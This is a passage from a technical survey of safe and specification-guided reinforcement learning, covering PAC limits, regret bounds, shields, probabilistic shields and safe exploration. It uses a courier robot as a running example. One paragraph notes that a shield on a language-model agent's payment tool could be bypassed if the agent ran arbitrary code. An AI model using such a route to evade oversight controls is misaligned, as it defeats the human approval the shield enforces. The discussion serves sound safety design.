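The argument also holds for objectives that don't use logic. Suppose the designer gives the courier a reward of 1 per delivery and maximises the long-run average. If the short route carries no risk, it earns 1/2 per step. If it carries a risk of one in a million per trip, it earns 0, because over an infinite run the robot eventually falls. The long route earns 1/3 either way. To come close to the best average, the agent has to find out whether the risk is exactly zero, and no finite number of safe trips can establish that.

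With a discounted reward, an agent that overlooks a small risk loses almost no return. For $\gamma=0.9$, raising the risk from zero to one in a million lowers the short route's return of 4.74 by about 0.000025.

Alur and colleagues conclude that no algorithm gives a PAC guarantee for average rewards either, since a reward of 1 for each safe step can encode a safety formula. According to *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-Regular Objectives in MDPs* (Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi, 2023), Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh had already argued in 2002, in work on average rewards, that nobody can know how fast an algorithm learns without knowing how long a policy takes to approach its long-run average. Kearns and Singh's guarantees therefore depend on this "mixing time".

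### Setting a deadline

The designer can make the requirement finitary, for example by asking for no fall in the first 10,000 steps. A robot with a one-step route out and a one-step route back makes 5,000 trips in that time. If the risk of a fall is one in a million per trip, the robot falls with probability 0.5%, so an agent that overlooks this risk stays within a tolerance of $\varepsilon=0.01$. The PAC guarantee follows because the agent can treat the task as a fixed-length task with a reward at the end, and efficient algorithms exist for such tasks.

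The number of samples can still be large. Suppose again that the robot has two equally long routes, and that one of them carries a five-in-a-million risk of a fall per trip. Over 5,000 trips on that route, the chance of a fall is 2.5%. Even if the robot splits its trips between the routes, the chance is about 1.2%, which is more than the tolerance. The argument from the proof then applies, and with $\delta=0.05$ the agent needs at least 460,000 samples. The guarantee also covers only the steps up to the deadline, so a policy that heads for the stairwell at step 10,001 satisfies the requirement.

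### Knowing the smallest probability

If the designer keeps the infinite horizon, she can instead supply information about the environment, most commonly a lower bound $p_{\min}$ on the nonzero transition probabilities. Suppose she knows that every possible transition in the building has probability at least 0.001. If the robot could fall on a route, the probability of 3,000 trips there without a fall would be at most $0.999^{3000}$, or about 5%. After 3,000 safe trips, the robot can rule out a fall on that route with 95% confidence. Without the lower bound, no number of safe trips would justify this conclusion.

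Yang and colleagues cite a 2014 algorithm by Tomáš Brázdil and colleagues that gives a PAC guarantee under this assumption. Fu and Topcu's guarantee from the same year is also consistent with the impossibility theorem. It depends on the time the MDP takes to reach a steady state, and according to Perez and colleagues, the algorithm also requires knowledge of which transitions are possible.

But a designer would probably struggle to find $p_{\min}$ for a real building. If she sets it too high, the guarantee no longer holds, and the data may not reveal the error. If the true risk were one in 10,000 per trip, the robot would have a 74% chance of surviving its 3,000 trips and wrongly concluding that the route was safe.

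### Recurrence time

Perez and colleagues replace $p_{\min}$ with a measure of how long the agent must watch a run to know how it will continue. Under a fixed policy, every run in a finite MDP eventually enters a set of states that it never leaves, and it keeps visiting every state in that set. The $\varepsilon$-recurrence time of the policy is the smallest $T$ such that, with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$, a run of length $T$ visits every state of such a set at least twice. The recurrence time of the MDP is the largest recurrence time of any deterministic policy that depends only on the current state.

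On the long route, the courier has visited the depot, the corridor and the customer twice each after five steps. On the short route, it can settle only in the stairwell. For $\varepsilon=0.05$, the run must therefore be long enough that the courier falls with probability at least 95%. If it falls on 1% of its trips, this takes about 300 trips, or 600 steps, so its recurrence time is about 600. If it fell on one trip in a million, the recurrence time would be about 6 million.

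Their algorithm, called ω-PAC, takes $T$ as an input and works on the product MDP:

1. It computes a threshold $k$ for the number of times the agent must try an action in a state before it trusts the observed frequencies.
2. It builds a model of the product. For each pair of state and action that the agent has tried $k$ times, the model uses the observed frequencies. Every other pair leads to an invented state that counts as satisfying the formula.
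3. It computes the best policy in this model. Because unknown actions look perfect, the policy tends to seek them out.
4. The agent follows the policy for $T$ steps from the start, and the algorithm updates its counts and its model.
5. It repeats the last two steps until the policy can no longer reach an unknown pair within $T$ steps, and then returns that policy.

The threshold is

$$k=\left\lceil\frac{|S|^2T^2}{2\varepsilon^2}\,\ln\frac{2|S||A|}{\delta}\right\rceil$$

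where $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of states and actions. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the returned policy is within $6\varepsilon$ of the best. The sample bound grows roughly as $|S|^3|A|T^3/\varepsilon^4$, so it is polynomial once $T$ counts as one of the parameters. The algorithm doesn't need to know in advance which transitions are possible.

Perez and colleagues tested it on a small grid where the agent had to keep visiting two cells without entering a trap. The product had 12 states and 4 actions, and $T$ was 19. With $\varepsilon=0.05$ and $\delta=0.1$, the formula gives a threshold of about 71 million tries for each state-action pair to guarantee a policy within 0.3 of the best. The program took about 40 minutes, and every policy they observed was optimal. On a chain of eight states, a much smaller threshold usually sufficed, so the bound is probably far from tight.

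The designer still has to know $T$, which depends on the same rare events. She can calculate an upper limit from $p_{\min}$:

$$T\le 2|S|\,\frac{\log(\varepsilon/2)}{\log\bigl(1-p_{\min}^{|S|}\bigr)}$$

For the courier's four states and $p_{\min}=0.01$, this limit is about 3 billion steps, although the true value is about 600. Since $k$ grows with the square of $T$, using the limit instead of the true value would make the threshold more than 20 trillion times larger. The recurrence time is most helpful when the designer can estimate it from her knowledge of the task, such as how long a round of deliveries takes and how quickly a bad route becomes apparent.

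### Reporting the error afterwards

An algorithm can also report the smallest $\varepsilon$ it can justify, without promising a value in advance. Yang and colleagues describe a 2019 algorithm of this kind by Pranav Ashok and colleagues for guarantee formulas such as F w. The designer sets a time budget, and the algorithm returns a policy and an $\varepsilon$. This $\varepsilon$ may be 1, a bound that every policy meets because two probabilities can't differ by more than 1.

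With such a result, a designer can at least judge what the agent has learned. If she receives $\varepsilon=0.02$, she can use the policy. If she receives $\varepsilon=1$, she knows that she must train longer or find out more about the environment. But she can't plan the length of training beforehand.

### Discounting the formula

If distant events make learning impossible, the designer can make them count for less. A discounted version of LTL gives each trace a score between 0 and 1 instead of judging it true or false. For example, F x might score $\gamma^i$ if x first occurs at step $i$, and G ¬x would score $1-\gamma^i$. Geometric LTL has a similar effect because its operators expire at random.

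Perez and colleagues warn that discounted versions have a significantly different meaning from ordinary LTL, and the courier shows how large the difference can be. On the short route, the robot falls at step 1, 3, 5 or later, and its expected score for G ¬x is

$$1-\frac{q\gamma}{1-(1-q)\gamma^2}$$

With $q=0.01$, this score is 0.67 for $\gamma=0.99$ and 0.955 for $\gamma=0.9$, though the true satisfaction probability is 0. The best possible score is 1, so with $\gamma=0.9$ and a tolerance of 0.05, a robot that is certain to fall counts as near-optimal.

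### Objectives that a finite prefix nearly settles

Yang, Littman and Carbin (2023) prove in *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* that every uniformly continuous objective is PAC-learnable. An objective assigns a score to each infinite run. It is uniformly continuous if, for every $\varepsilon$, there is a number of steps $H$ such that any two runs with the same first $H$ steps have scores within $\varepsilon$ of each other. Here they require only that $N$ be finite and independent of the transition probabilities, not that it be polynomial.

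A discounted return with rewards between 0 and 1 passes the test because rewards after step $H$ add at most $\gamma^H/(1-\gamma)$. For $\gamma=0.9$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, 44 steps are enough. Under an LTL formula, a run scores 0 or 1, so for $\varepsilon<1$ the first $H$ steps would have to determine the score exactly. Only finitary formulas meet this condition, which agrees with the earlier theorem.

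The proof treats the whole history of the first $H$ steps as a state, gives a reward at step $H$, and applies a known algorithm for tasks of fixed length. This shows that a guarantee exists but isn't a practical way to learn, because with four states, two actions and $H=44$, there can be up to $8^{44}$ histories, or about $5\times10^{39}$.

Often the easiest way to apply the test is to write a program that computes the score of any run to any desired accuracy. If such a program exists, the objective is uniformly continuous, and an agent can learn it with a finite amount of computation as well as a finite number of samples. Yang and colleagues use this to show that reward machines with a discount factor, geometric LTL, and Bozkurt and colleagues' scheme with two discount factors are all PAC-learnable. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, though Yang and colleagues know of no PAC-learnable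 objective in the literature that fails to meet it.

These guarantees apply to the substitute objective at fixed settings, not to the formula it replaces. With a reward for each delivery and $\gamma=0.9$, the courier's short route has the higher return, so a PAC guarantee only means that the agent will probably learn to take that route.

### Counting the losses during learning

Regret measures how much the agent loses over the whole of its training. If $v_k$ is the satisfaction probability of the policy it uses in episode $k$, and $v^*$ is the best possible, the regret after $K$ episodes is

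$$R(K)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}(v^*-v_k)$$

Each term is at most 1, so no algorithm's regret can exceed $K$. A regret guarantee is useful when it implies that $R(K)/K$ approaches 0, because the average policy then becomes nearly optimal.

*Regret-Free Reinforcement Learning for Temporal Logic Specifications* (Majumdar, Salamati and Soudjani, 2024; published at ICML 2025) proves a regret bound for LTL that grows as $\sqrt K$, up to logarithmic factors. The algorithm uses $p_{\min}$ to learn which transitions are possible, then finds the end components of the product from the graph of these transitions. The task is then to reach an accepting end component while avoiding the others.

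In each episode, the algorithm then forms an interval around every estimated probability and computes the best policy under the most favourable values in those intervals. The agent follows this policy until it reaches the goal or a deadline. If it enters a bad state, it returns to the start and continues. The deadline grows slowly from episode to episode, so that the agent rarely runs out of time but never continues a hopeless run forever.

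The assumption about $p_{\min}$, or something like it, is necessary. Suppose an algorithm had a regret bound that grew more slowly than $K$ and didn't depend on the transition probabilities. The agent could train until its average regret was below $\varepsilon$, then pick one of its past policies at random and follow it. Averaged over that choice, its performance would be within $\varepsilon$ of the best, which would amount to the PAC guarantee that Yang and colleagues ruled out.

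In the worst case, the number of episodes is again very large. The limit that Majumdar and colleagues prove for the deadline contains $p_{\min}^{|S|}$, as does the limit on the recurrence time. For a task with four states, two actions, $p_{\min}=0.01$ and $\delta=0.05$, the regret bound with this limit drops below the trivial value $K$ only after more than $10^{17}$ episodes. The deadlines the algorithm computes during training may be far shorter than this limit. In a grid world, the algorithm converged in fewer episodes than ω-PAC.

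### Starting from a prior

Bayesian methods express what the designer knows about the environment as a prior, a probability distribution over possible MDPs. *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications* (Hau and Abate, 2026) adds the agent's current belief to the product state, alongside the environment state and the automaton state. The agent can then value an action for what it would learn from it. It draws possible MDPs from its belief, simulates how each might continue, and picks the action with the best average result. In small environments, updating the belief only requires counting transitions. In continuous ones, the method trains several neural networks to predict the next state and shifts belief towards those that predict well.

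They compared their method with one that doesn't learn a model, on a slippery grid of 100 cells and on the pole-balancing task Cart-Pole. For "visit one goal, then another, and never enter the unsafe cells", their method converged in 75 episodes instead of 125 and satisfied the formula in 99.4% of tests instead of 96.8%. For other tasks the final results were closer, and in Cart-Pole both methods achieved the maximum score. Much of the speed came from extra rewards for progress through the automaton. Without these rewards, the success rate after 75 episodes on a task with three goals in sequence fell from 99.8% to 5.7%.

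Hau and Abate give no PAC or regret bound. They describe their policy as maximising the satisfaction probability, but the planner maximises a discounted reward for reaching accepting states, and the two objectives can have different optimal policies.

Even without discounting, the agent's conclusions about an infinite run would depend on its prior. Suppose the courier's prior treats every risk between 0 and 1 on a route as equally likely. After 1,000 safe trips, it expects to survive another 1,000 with probability 50%, and to survive forever with probability 0. If it instead starts with a 50% chance that the route has no risk at all, the same 1,000 trips raise that chance to 99.9%. Two couriers with these different priors would still disagree about the probability of surviving forever after any finite number of further safe trips, even if they had seen the same evidence.

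## Keeping to the specification during exploration

A courier that isn't told the risk of the short route will discover it by falling, after 100 trips on average. Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) state in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* that nobody can certify any policy as safe without assumptions about the environment. So the designer has to tell the agent something in advance. Depending on the method, this may be a map of possible dangers, their probabilities, a policy already known to be safe, or a limit on how abruptly conditions change from one place to the next.

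### How a shield works

A shield stands between the agent and the environment and stops actions that could lead to a violation. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, construct one before training begins, from a safety formula such as G ¬x:

1. They translate the formula into a safety automaton, which reads the trace and enters an error state at the first violation.
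2. The designer writes an abstraction, a finite-state model of which observations can follow which actions. It contains no probabilities and can leave out everything irrelevant to safety, but it must allow everything the real environment can do.
3. The automaton and the abstraction together define a game. In each round the environment picks any observation that the abstraction allows, and the system replies with an action. The system loses if the automaton ever reaches its error state.
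4. An algorithm computes the winning region, the set of game states from which the system can avoid the error state forever, whatever the environment does. It starts with all states except the error state, removes those where the environment has a move with no safe reply, and repeats this until nothing changes.
5. During training and afterwards, the shield allows only actions that keep the game inside the winning region.

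Because of the fourth step, the shield acts well before a violation. Alshiekh and colleagues illustrate this with a water tank that holds 100 litres and must never overflow or run dry. An open valve lets in 1 to 2 litres per second, up to 1 litre per second flows out, and each new valve setting must last at least three seconds. The shield forbids opening the valve above 93 litres, since three seconds of inflow could add 6 litres. If the level is too low, the shield keeps the valve open until it reaches 4 litres, since three seconds with the valve closed could drain 3. The game for this small problem has 602 states. Within these limits, the agent is free to learn which filling levels save energy, without anyone having to model energy use in advance.

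For the courier, the abstraction is a map on which the action "short" may lead to the customer or the stairwell, and no action leads out of the stairwell. The winning region consists of the depot, the corridor and the customer. The shield therefore blocks the short route from the first step, and the robot never falls, even though it has not been given the probability of a fall.

If the designer leaves the stairwell off the map, "short" appears to lead only to the customer, so the shield allows it and the robot falls as often as it would without a shield. In Alshiekh and colleagues' game, the system wins automatically once the environment does something the abstraction rules out, because the shield only has to work in environments that match the abstraction.

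### What the guarantee depends on

A shield is guaranteed to work because the run starts in the winning region, every allowed action keeps it there, and there is always at least one allowed action. This guarantee doesn't depend on how the agent chooses among the allowed actions, so it holds even with an untrained neural network, a badly designed reward or a learning algorithm that never converges.

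A shield's safety guarantee depends on the abstraction, on the robot detecting propositions correctly, and on the shield staying active after training. A shield can either give the agent a list of safe actions to choose from, or wait for the agent's choice and replace it if it is unsafe. When the shield replaces an action, the agent can receive either a penalty for its unsafe choice or the reward that the replacement earned. The final policy may still contain unsafe actions if the agent is penalized, and the agent has no reason to avoid them if it receives the replacement's reward.

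Alshiekh and colleagues also prove that the shield interferes as little as possible given its abstraction of the environment, which here is the map. It blocks an action only if, in some environment consistent with the abstraction, that action could lead to a violation that nothing afterwards could prevent. If the building's staff have fenced off the stairwell but the map doesn't show the fence, the courier will always take the long route. It will never discover the fence, because the shield blocks the actions that would reveal it.

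These shields enforce only safety formulas, so they can prevent a fall but can't make the robot deliver. *Follow the STARs* (2025) extends shielding to ω-regular requirements, which include GF w.

It also stresses that a shield treats the policy as a black box. The agent could therefore be a language model that acts by calling tools. Suppose the rule is "no payment before a person approves it". The automaton needs two states, "not yet approved" and "approved", and the shield blocks the payment tool in the first. The designer needs no map, because the forbidden event is the agent's own action and every call passes through the shield before it runs. The guarantee covers only those calls, so an agent that can also run arbitrary code might make the payment another way. An agent that waits for an approval that never comes obeys the rule without finishing its task, so an evaluation of such a shield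 needs to measure task success as well as violations.

### Shields that accept some risk

A classical shield blocks an action if it could lead to a violation with any probability, which can leave the agent with very few actions. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (2018) introduced a threshold δ from 0 to 1. The designer must now supply probabilities as well as a map. For each action, a program computes the probability of a violation if the agent then acts as safely as it can. The shield allows the action if δ times this probability is no higher than the lowest risk available in that state. With δ = 1 it allows only the safest actions, with δ = 0.5 it allows actions with up to twice the minimum risk, and with δ = 0 it blocks nothing. The courier can always choose a route with no risk, so any δ above 0 still rules out the short route.

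Other shields use an absolute limit. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a standard version, which allows an action if the agent can still complete the next $h$ steps safely with probability at least $1-\theta$. With $\theta=0.05$, the courier may take the short route, because its risk would be only 1% if it took the long route on every later trip. The same calculation applies at each visit to the depot, so the shield never blocks the short route, and a courier that takes it every time falls within 100 steps with probability 39.5%.

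Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) prove in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* that a shield that instead limits the total risk cannot, in general, also leave every safe policy alone. This holds for any limit strictly between 0 and 1. Their counterexample, with a limit of 50%, amounts to a lift that takes a robot to the first or second floor with equal probability. On each floor, one action is safe and the other always ends in a fall.

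A policy that takes the dangerous action only on the first floor meets the limit, and so does one that takes it only on the second. If a policy takes it on both, the robot always falls. Suppose the robot arrives on the first floor and chooses the dangerous action. If the shield blocks the action, it interferes with a policy that may be safe. If the shield allows the action, it must block the dangerous action on the second floor, which interferes with the safe policy that takes it only there. The right decision therefore depends on what the robot would have done if it had arrived on the second floor instead.

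Heck and colleagues therefore propose shields that give up part of one goal. A pessimistic shield calculates as if the policy behaved as dangerously as possible on every path not taken, and an optimistic shield as if it behaved as safely as possible there. The optimistic shield keeps a running total of the extra risk the policy has taken, weighting each choice by the probability of reaching it. A shield is saturated if it satisfies the limit but would break it by allowing any further policy.

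| Shield | Lift, limit 50% | Courier that always wants the short route, limit 2% | Always keeps to the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic | blocks the dangerous action on both floors | always long | yes |
| Optimistic | allows it on both floors | two short trips, then always long | no |
| Saturated | can allow it on one floor | can allow two short trips, then almost always long | yes |

The courier's two short trips have a combined risk of $0.01+0.99\times0.01=0.0199$, and a third would raise it to 0.0297. The optimistic shield happens to work here because a robot that always tries to take the short route has no other paths on which to use the same allowance again.

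Saturated shields always exist, but Heck and colleagues know of no direct way to compute one. They approximate one by starting with a shield that allows only the safest actions. They then go through a log of the agent's choices and permit each one if the worst policy the shield would then allow still meets the limit. The order matters, since permitting the dangerous action on the first floor rules it out on the second. The shield can also add permissions during training, but only between episodes. If it added them mid-episode, it would permit the dangerous action on whichever floor the robot reached. In their experiments, the shields built during training permitted significantly more than the other safe shields, though a permissive shield may need a very large log.

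*Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) avoids guessing about other paths by adding the remaining permitted risk to the state and having the agent choose, with each action, how to divide this allowance among the possible next states. In the lift example, the robot has to decide which floor gets the allowance before the lift moves. A courier with an allowance of 0.02 has about 0.0101 left after one short trip and 0.0001 after two. The paper proves that every policy that depends only on this enlarged state is safe, and that the best of them comes close to the best safe policy for the original problem. The designer still has to use a model to compute an upper bound on the lowest achievable risk in each state.

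Someone who has no model may be able to build a shield from data. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) works from a fixed dataset. It replaces each unknown probability with an interval, and the shield uses the worst values in the intervals. If no action in a state meets the threshold, the shield allows the one that comes closest and any others within a chosen distance of it, so it no longer enforces the threshold in that state. The original dilemma also returns wherever data are missing. For a route that nobody has tried, the interval for the risk of a fall runs from 0 to 1. A shield that uses the worst value blocks the route, so the robot never collects data about it, while a shield that uses the best value allows the route, and the robot may fall while learning the risk.

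### Violations that later caution can't cancel

An agent that learns in a CMDP with neither a map nor data will usually exceed its budget at some point. How serious this looks depends on how one adds up the violations. If $\pi_k$ is the policy in episode $k$ and $d$ is the budget, one can compute either

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K}\bigl(J_C(\pi_k)-d\bigr)\qquad\text{or}\qquad\sum_{k=1}^{K}\max\bigl(0,\,J_C(\pi_k)-d\bigr).$$

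In the sum on the left, an episode below the budget cancels one above it. In the sum on the right, it doesn't.

The two sums diverge for the courier that learned a Lagrange multiplier. It kept switching between the routes and met its budget only on average, so the left-hand sum stays close to 0 however long training lasts. But it exceeded the budget by 0.0305 in about 40% of the rounds, so the right-hand sum grows by about 0.012 per round and reaches about 12 after 1,000 rounds. A proof that the left-hand sum grows slowly therefore doesn't rule out a robot that exceeds its budget this often forever. When violations do lasting damage, only the right-hand sum is informative, because later rounds under budget don't undo the damage.

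An agent can exceed the budget early in training even if the right-hand sum grows slowly. The strictest requirement is that the sum stay at 0, so that every policy the agent uses is within the budget. Vignola and colleagues observe that many CMDP algorithms don't meet this requirement because they are safe only once they have converged.

### What a safe starting policy and a margin buy

Suppose the designer tells the robot only that the long route is safe. The budget is 0.02 and the long route has an expected cost of zero, which leaves a margin of 0.02. In each episode, the robot can take the short route on its first trip with probability 0.02 and use the long route at all other times. Even if the short route always ended in a fall, the expected cost would be no more than 0.02, so the robot can try it about once in 50 episodes without exceeding its budget. After ten safe trials, it can be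 95% confident that the risk is below 26%, and can raise the probability of a trial to about 0.077. A full proof would have to allow for checking the data repeatedly. The robot needs the safe policy to have something to do in the other 49 episodes, and it could never try the short route without the margin.

SOOPER, an algorithm by Wendl and colleagues, uses a safe starting policy for tasks with continuous states. Before each action, the agent adds the cost it has already incurred to a pessimistic estimate of the further cost if it took the action and then switched to the safe policy. It takes the action if the total is below the budget and otherwise switches to the safe policy. Between episodes, the agent trains in a learned model of the environment. Each simulated run ends as soon as the agent would have had to switch, and the final reward is a cautious estimate of what the safe policy would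 earn from there. The agent thus learns to avoid switching when it can safely earn more by continuing. A bonus for uncertain states encourages it to collect data that will give it more choices later.

The proof that every episode stays within the budget assumes Gaussian noise, smooth dynamics with known bounds, and a starting policy that is safe under every model the agent initially considers possible. Under these assumptions, the agent's regret in reward also grows more slowly than the number of episodes if the dynamics are simple enough to learn quickly.

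The switching rule needs care when costs are rare and large, because it adds up the costs that have occurred, not the risks that the agent has run. Suppose the courier knows that the risk is 1%. At every visit to the depot it has incurred no cost, and one more short trip followed by the long route would cost at most 0.01, which is below 0.02. The rule so lets it take the short route every time, with an expected cost of 0.0505. The courier has discrete states and lies outside the theorem's assumptions, but a designer shouldn't apply the rule to such a problem. The optimistic shield of Heck and colleagues stops the courier after two trips because it counts each risk when the courier takes it.

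Vignola and colleagues, some of whom also worked on SOOPER, make the margin explicit. They assume that some policy stays at least Δ below the budget under every model in a known class. Their algorithm, SBSRL, then works as follows:

1. It draws $M$ possible versions of the environment from a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions, and adjusts them as data arrive.
2. It looks for the policy with the highest predicted reward among those that stay within a slightly reduced budget in all $M$ versions.
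3. It also requires the policy to visit states about which the model is uncertain. If the most rewarding policy already does so, this changes nothing.
4. When no safe policy can gather enough new information, exploration ends.

With enough versions, at least one is probably close to the real environment, and the reduction in the budget covers the remaining error. The reduction has to be smaller than the margin Δ, or the agent might have no policy to start with. The margin therefore determines how much model error the proof allows. With four state variables, episodes of 100 steps, costs of up to 1 per step and noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, a margin of 1 allows an error of less than 0.000005 in the predicted next state.

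The requirement on the number of versions is just as demanding. If the bound on the prior model's error, $B$, is 3 and the permitted failure probability for this step is 5%, the formula requires at least 200 million versions, and the small tolerance raises that number further. Vignola and colleagues acknowledge that the bound can be large and report that far fewer versions are enough in practice.

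Under the paper's assumptions, SBSRL keeps every episode within the budget with high probability and stops after finitely many episodes with a near-optimal policy. This policy is near-optimal only among those that the agent can reach from its starting policy through a continuous series of safe policies, so the agent will not find a much better policy that lies beyond a stretch of unsafe ones.

### Results with neural networks

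These proofs don't cover neural networks. In their larger experiments, both groups replaced the Gaussian process with an ensemble of networks and treated disagreement among the networks as a measure of uncertainty. The networks are not guaranteed to disagree wherever their predictions are wrong.

SOOPER nevertheless performed well in experiments. Wendl and colleagues trained starting policies in simulators with deliberately wrong dynamics, then continued training under the correct dynamics. Across five tasks with five random seeds each, SOOPER stayed within its budgets throughout training and matched or outperformed every other method that did so. They then tested it on a real remote-controlled car, steered 60 times per second, that had to reach a goal behind three tyres. Across five seeds, the car kept to its limit throughout training and ended up earning roughly twice the reward of its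 starting policy.

Vignola and colleagues tested how much the pessimism matters. On two simulated balancing tasks, using Gaussian processes, SBSRL stayed within the budget in every episode, while a variant that checked the budget only in the average model exceeded it in both tasks. On a physical race car, using an ensemble and three seeds, SBSRL improved on its starting policy while staying within the budget, and the averaging variant incurred higher costs. Taking the spread of the models into account therefore helps in practice, but a handful of seeds can't show that violations are as rare as a proof would guarantee.

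Lim, Jeong and Lee (2026), in *Safe-Support Q-Learning*, assume more and prove less about safety. The designer supplies a random policy that never leaves the safe states, and the agent collects all its data with that policy. It then learns a better one whose probability for each action is proportional to

$$\tilde\pi_b(a\mid s)\,e^{Q(s,a)/\lambda},$$

where $\tilde\pi_b$ is a slightly smoothed version of the designer's policy and $\lambda$ controls how closely the agent follows it. The factor $\tilde\pi_b$ lowers the probability of actions for which the agent has no data and whose Q-values may be far too high. Training is safe by assumption. The learned policy has no such protection, because the smoothing gives every action some probability, including those the designer's policy avoids.

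In the grid world FrozenLake, the learned policy succeeded more often than the policy that collected the data. In Cart-Pole, it usually kept the pole closer to upright than policies from other methods with similar returns. Performance dropped when the estimate of the safe policy was imperfect. Lim and colleagues attribute this to the method's reliance on the data, since some competing methods benefited from extrapolating.

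### Inferring safety from nearby places

In all the CMDP methods above, the budget limits an expected cost. *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (Murali, Deka and Baumann, 2026) proves a stronger guarantee for a simpler setting, that with high probability the agent never enters an unsafe state. The agent moves among finitely many states and knows exactly where each action leads. It doesn't know how safe each state is, but it receives a noisy measurement of safety in each state it visits. The designer also supplies a set of safe starting states and a Lipschitz constant $L$, which limits how much safety can change per unit of distance.

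Their example is a rover on Mars that must avoid slopes steeper than 29 degrees, which is a gradient of 0.554. If the rover is confident that the gradient where it stands is at most 0.45, then with $L=0.08$ per grid cell it can conclude that the gradient in the next cell is at most 0.53, which is safe. Two cells away the bound is 0.61, so it can't yet certify that cell. The rover enters a new cell only if it can also get back to the cells it has already certified. The safe area grows outwards from the starting point.

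Earlier methods of this kind estimated safety with Gaussian processes, whose computing time grows with the cube of the number of measurements. Murali and colleagues use a weighted average of nearby measurements, which takes constant time to update but needs more measurements. On a 40 × 40 grid of real Martian terrain, their method explored in 0.79 seconds with no violations, while the older method took 10.73 seconds and had one violation. The paper also reports that the new method certified 1,979 states as safe, compared with 674 for the older one. But 1,979 can't be a count of distinct cells, since the grid has only 1,600 and a sixth of them are unsafe, so the claim of nearly three times as many safe states is doubtful.

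The proof requires the true $L$, and the measured terrain must satisfy it everywhere. A crater rim could easily violate this condition, and a stairwell does. The courier's floor is level up to the edge of the first step, so the method, using slope measurements, would certify the next metre as safe. To use the method there, the designer would have to give the robot a measurement that changes gradually as it approaches danger, such as its distance from the nearest drop.

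## Training and checking neural-network policies

A courier that navigates by camera can't use a table of Q-values, because it almost never sees the same image twice. It needs a neural network, which generalises from the states it has visited to similar ones. But Watkins and Dayan proved convergence only for tables, and most of the later guarantees for learning from formulas, reward machines and budgets also assume finitely many states. A designer who uses a network therefore has to check the trained policy.

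### How learned values can diverge

An agent that stores its value estimates in a table can correct one without changing the others. If it uses a neural network instead, correcting the estimate for one state also changes the estimates for other states, possibly including the next state, whose estimate the agent used to compute the correction.

*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) gives an example with two states. The first always leads to the second, the second always leads back to itself, and there are no rewards, so both true values are 0. The learner has a single parameter $\theta$. It estimates the first state's value as $\theta$ and the second's as $2\theta$. With $\gamma=0.99$, it makes two kinds of correction:

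- After a step from the first state, the estimate is $\theta$ but the target is $0.99\times2\theta=1.98\theta$. The learner raises $\theta$ to close the gap, which raises the target as well.
- After a step from the second state, the estimate is $2\theta$ and the target is $1.98\theta$, so the learner lowers $\theta$ slightly.

If 99% of the data come from the first state, the increases outweigh the decreases. With a learning rate of 0.1, $\theta$ grows by almost 10% per update on average, so an initial error of 1 grows to more than 10,000 after 100 updates. In one long, uninterrupted run, nearly all the data would come from the second state, and $\theta$ would shrink to 0.

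How much data from the first state the learner can tolerate depends on the discount factor.

| Discount factor | Largest share of data from the first state without divergence |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 33% |
| 0.99 | 3.9% |
| 0.999 | 0.4% |

Ordinary training can easily exceed these limits. If every training episode lasts 20 steps and starts in the same initial state, that state makes up 5% of the data, which exceeds the limit for a discount factor of 0.99.

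Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto named the conditions for this failure the "deadly triad": function approximation, bootstrapping (learning from one's own estimate of the next state) and off-policy learning (using data that another policy collected, or in which states appear in different proportions than the policy being learned would produce). Q-learning with a network combines all three. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) recounts how Leemon Baird made Q-learning diverge in a 1995 example with six states and a linear approximation. It contrasts this with Gerald Tesauro's successful backgammon program, which also used function approximation and bootstrapping but learned from games played by its current policy.

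Deep Q-networks, the best-known combination of Q-learning with neural networks, train on random samples of stored past transitions. They also compute targets from an older copy of the network, so that a correction doesn't immediately change its own target. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says that these measures stabilise training but that the convergence guarantees don't automatically carry over.

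Some methods have proofs, but of weaker results. Baird proposed one that always converges, though possibly to different values than Q-learning aims for. *Non-Asymptotic Convergence of Stochastic Iterative Algorithms* (2026) describes a stable variant of Q-learning for linear approximations. More data reduces its error only to a limit set by how well the approximation can represent the true values.

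Learning from formulas makes these problems harder to avoid, because the reward schemes need discount factors close to 1. Kazemi and colleagues point out that most algorithms for discounted values become less stable with such factors, and that a network may not be precise enough to tell the best action from the others. For the courier with two discount factors, 0.99 and 0.99999, always taking the long route was worth 0.998 and always taking the short route was worth 0.497. But Q-learning compares single actions, and taking the short route once and the long route from then on is worth 0.988, so the network has to distinguish 0.988 from 0.998. If the robot fell on one trip in a thousand, the difference would be about 0.001.

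### Cost estimates that come out too low

Agents that learn under a budget usually train a second network to estimate future cost. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (Gao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) explains why this network's estimates tend to be too low. When the agent is over budget, it looks for the action with the lowest estimated cost, which is often one whose cost the network has underestimated.

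Suppose two actions both have a true expected cost of 0.02, and each estimate is independently too high or too low by 0.01 with equal probability. The lower estimate is 0.01 in three cases out of four and 0.03 in the fourth, so it averages 0.015. With ten such actions, the lowest estimate would almost always be 0.01. The agent then uses the lowest estimate as the target for earlier states, so the error spreads to them.

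Gao and colleagues compared learned cost estimates with true costs for CPO and for a primal-dual method with a more careful rule for adjusting the multiplier. They measured the true costs by averaging over 1,000 episodes under the current policy. Both methods consistently and significantly underestimated the cost across several environments.

*Don't Trade Off Safety* (2025) notes that an error in estimated reward does no damage as long as the actions are still ranked correctly. The estimated cost has to be accurate, however, because the agent compares it with a fixed budget. The paper deals with learning from a fixed dataset, where the agent can't correct a mistaken estimate by trying the action. It trains several cost networks and uses their average plus a multiple of their standard deviation as the cost estimate, which rules out some safe policies.

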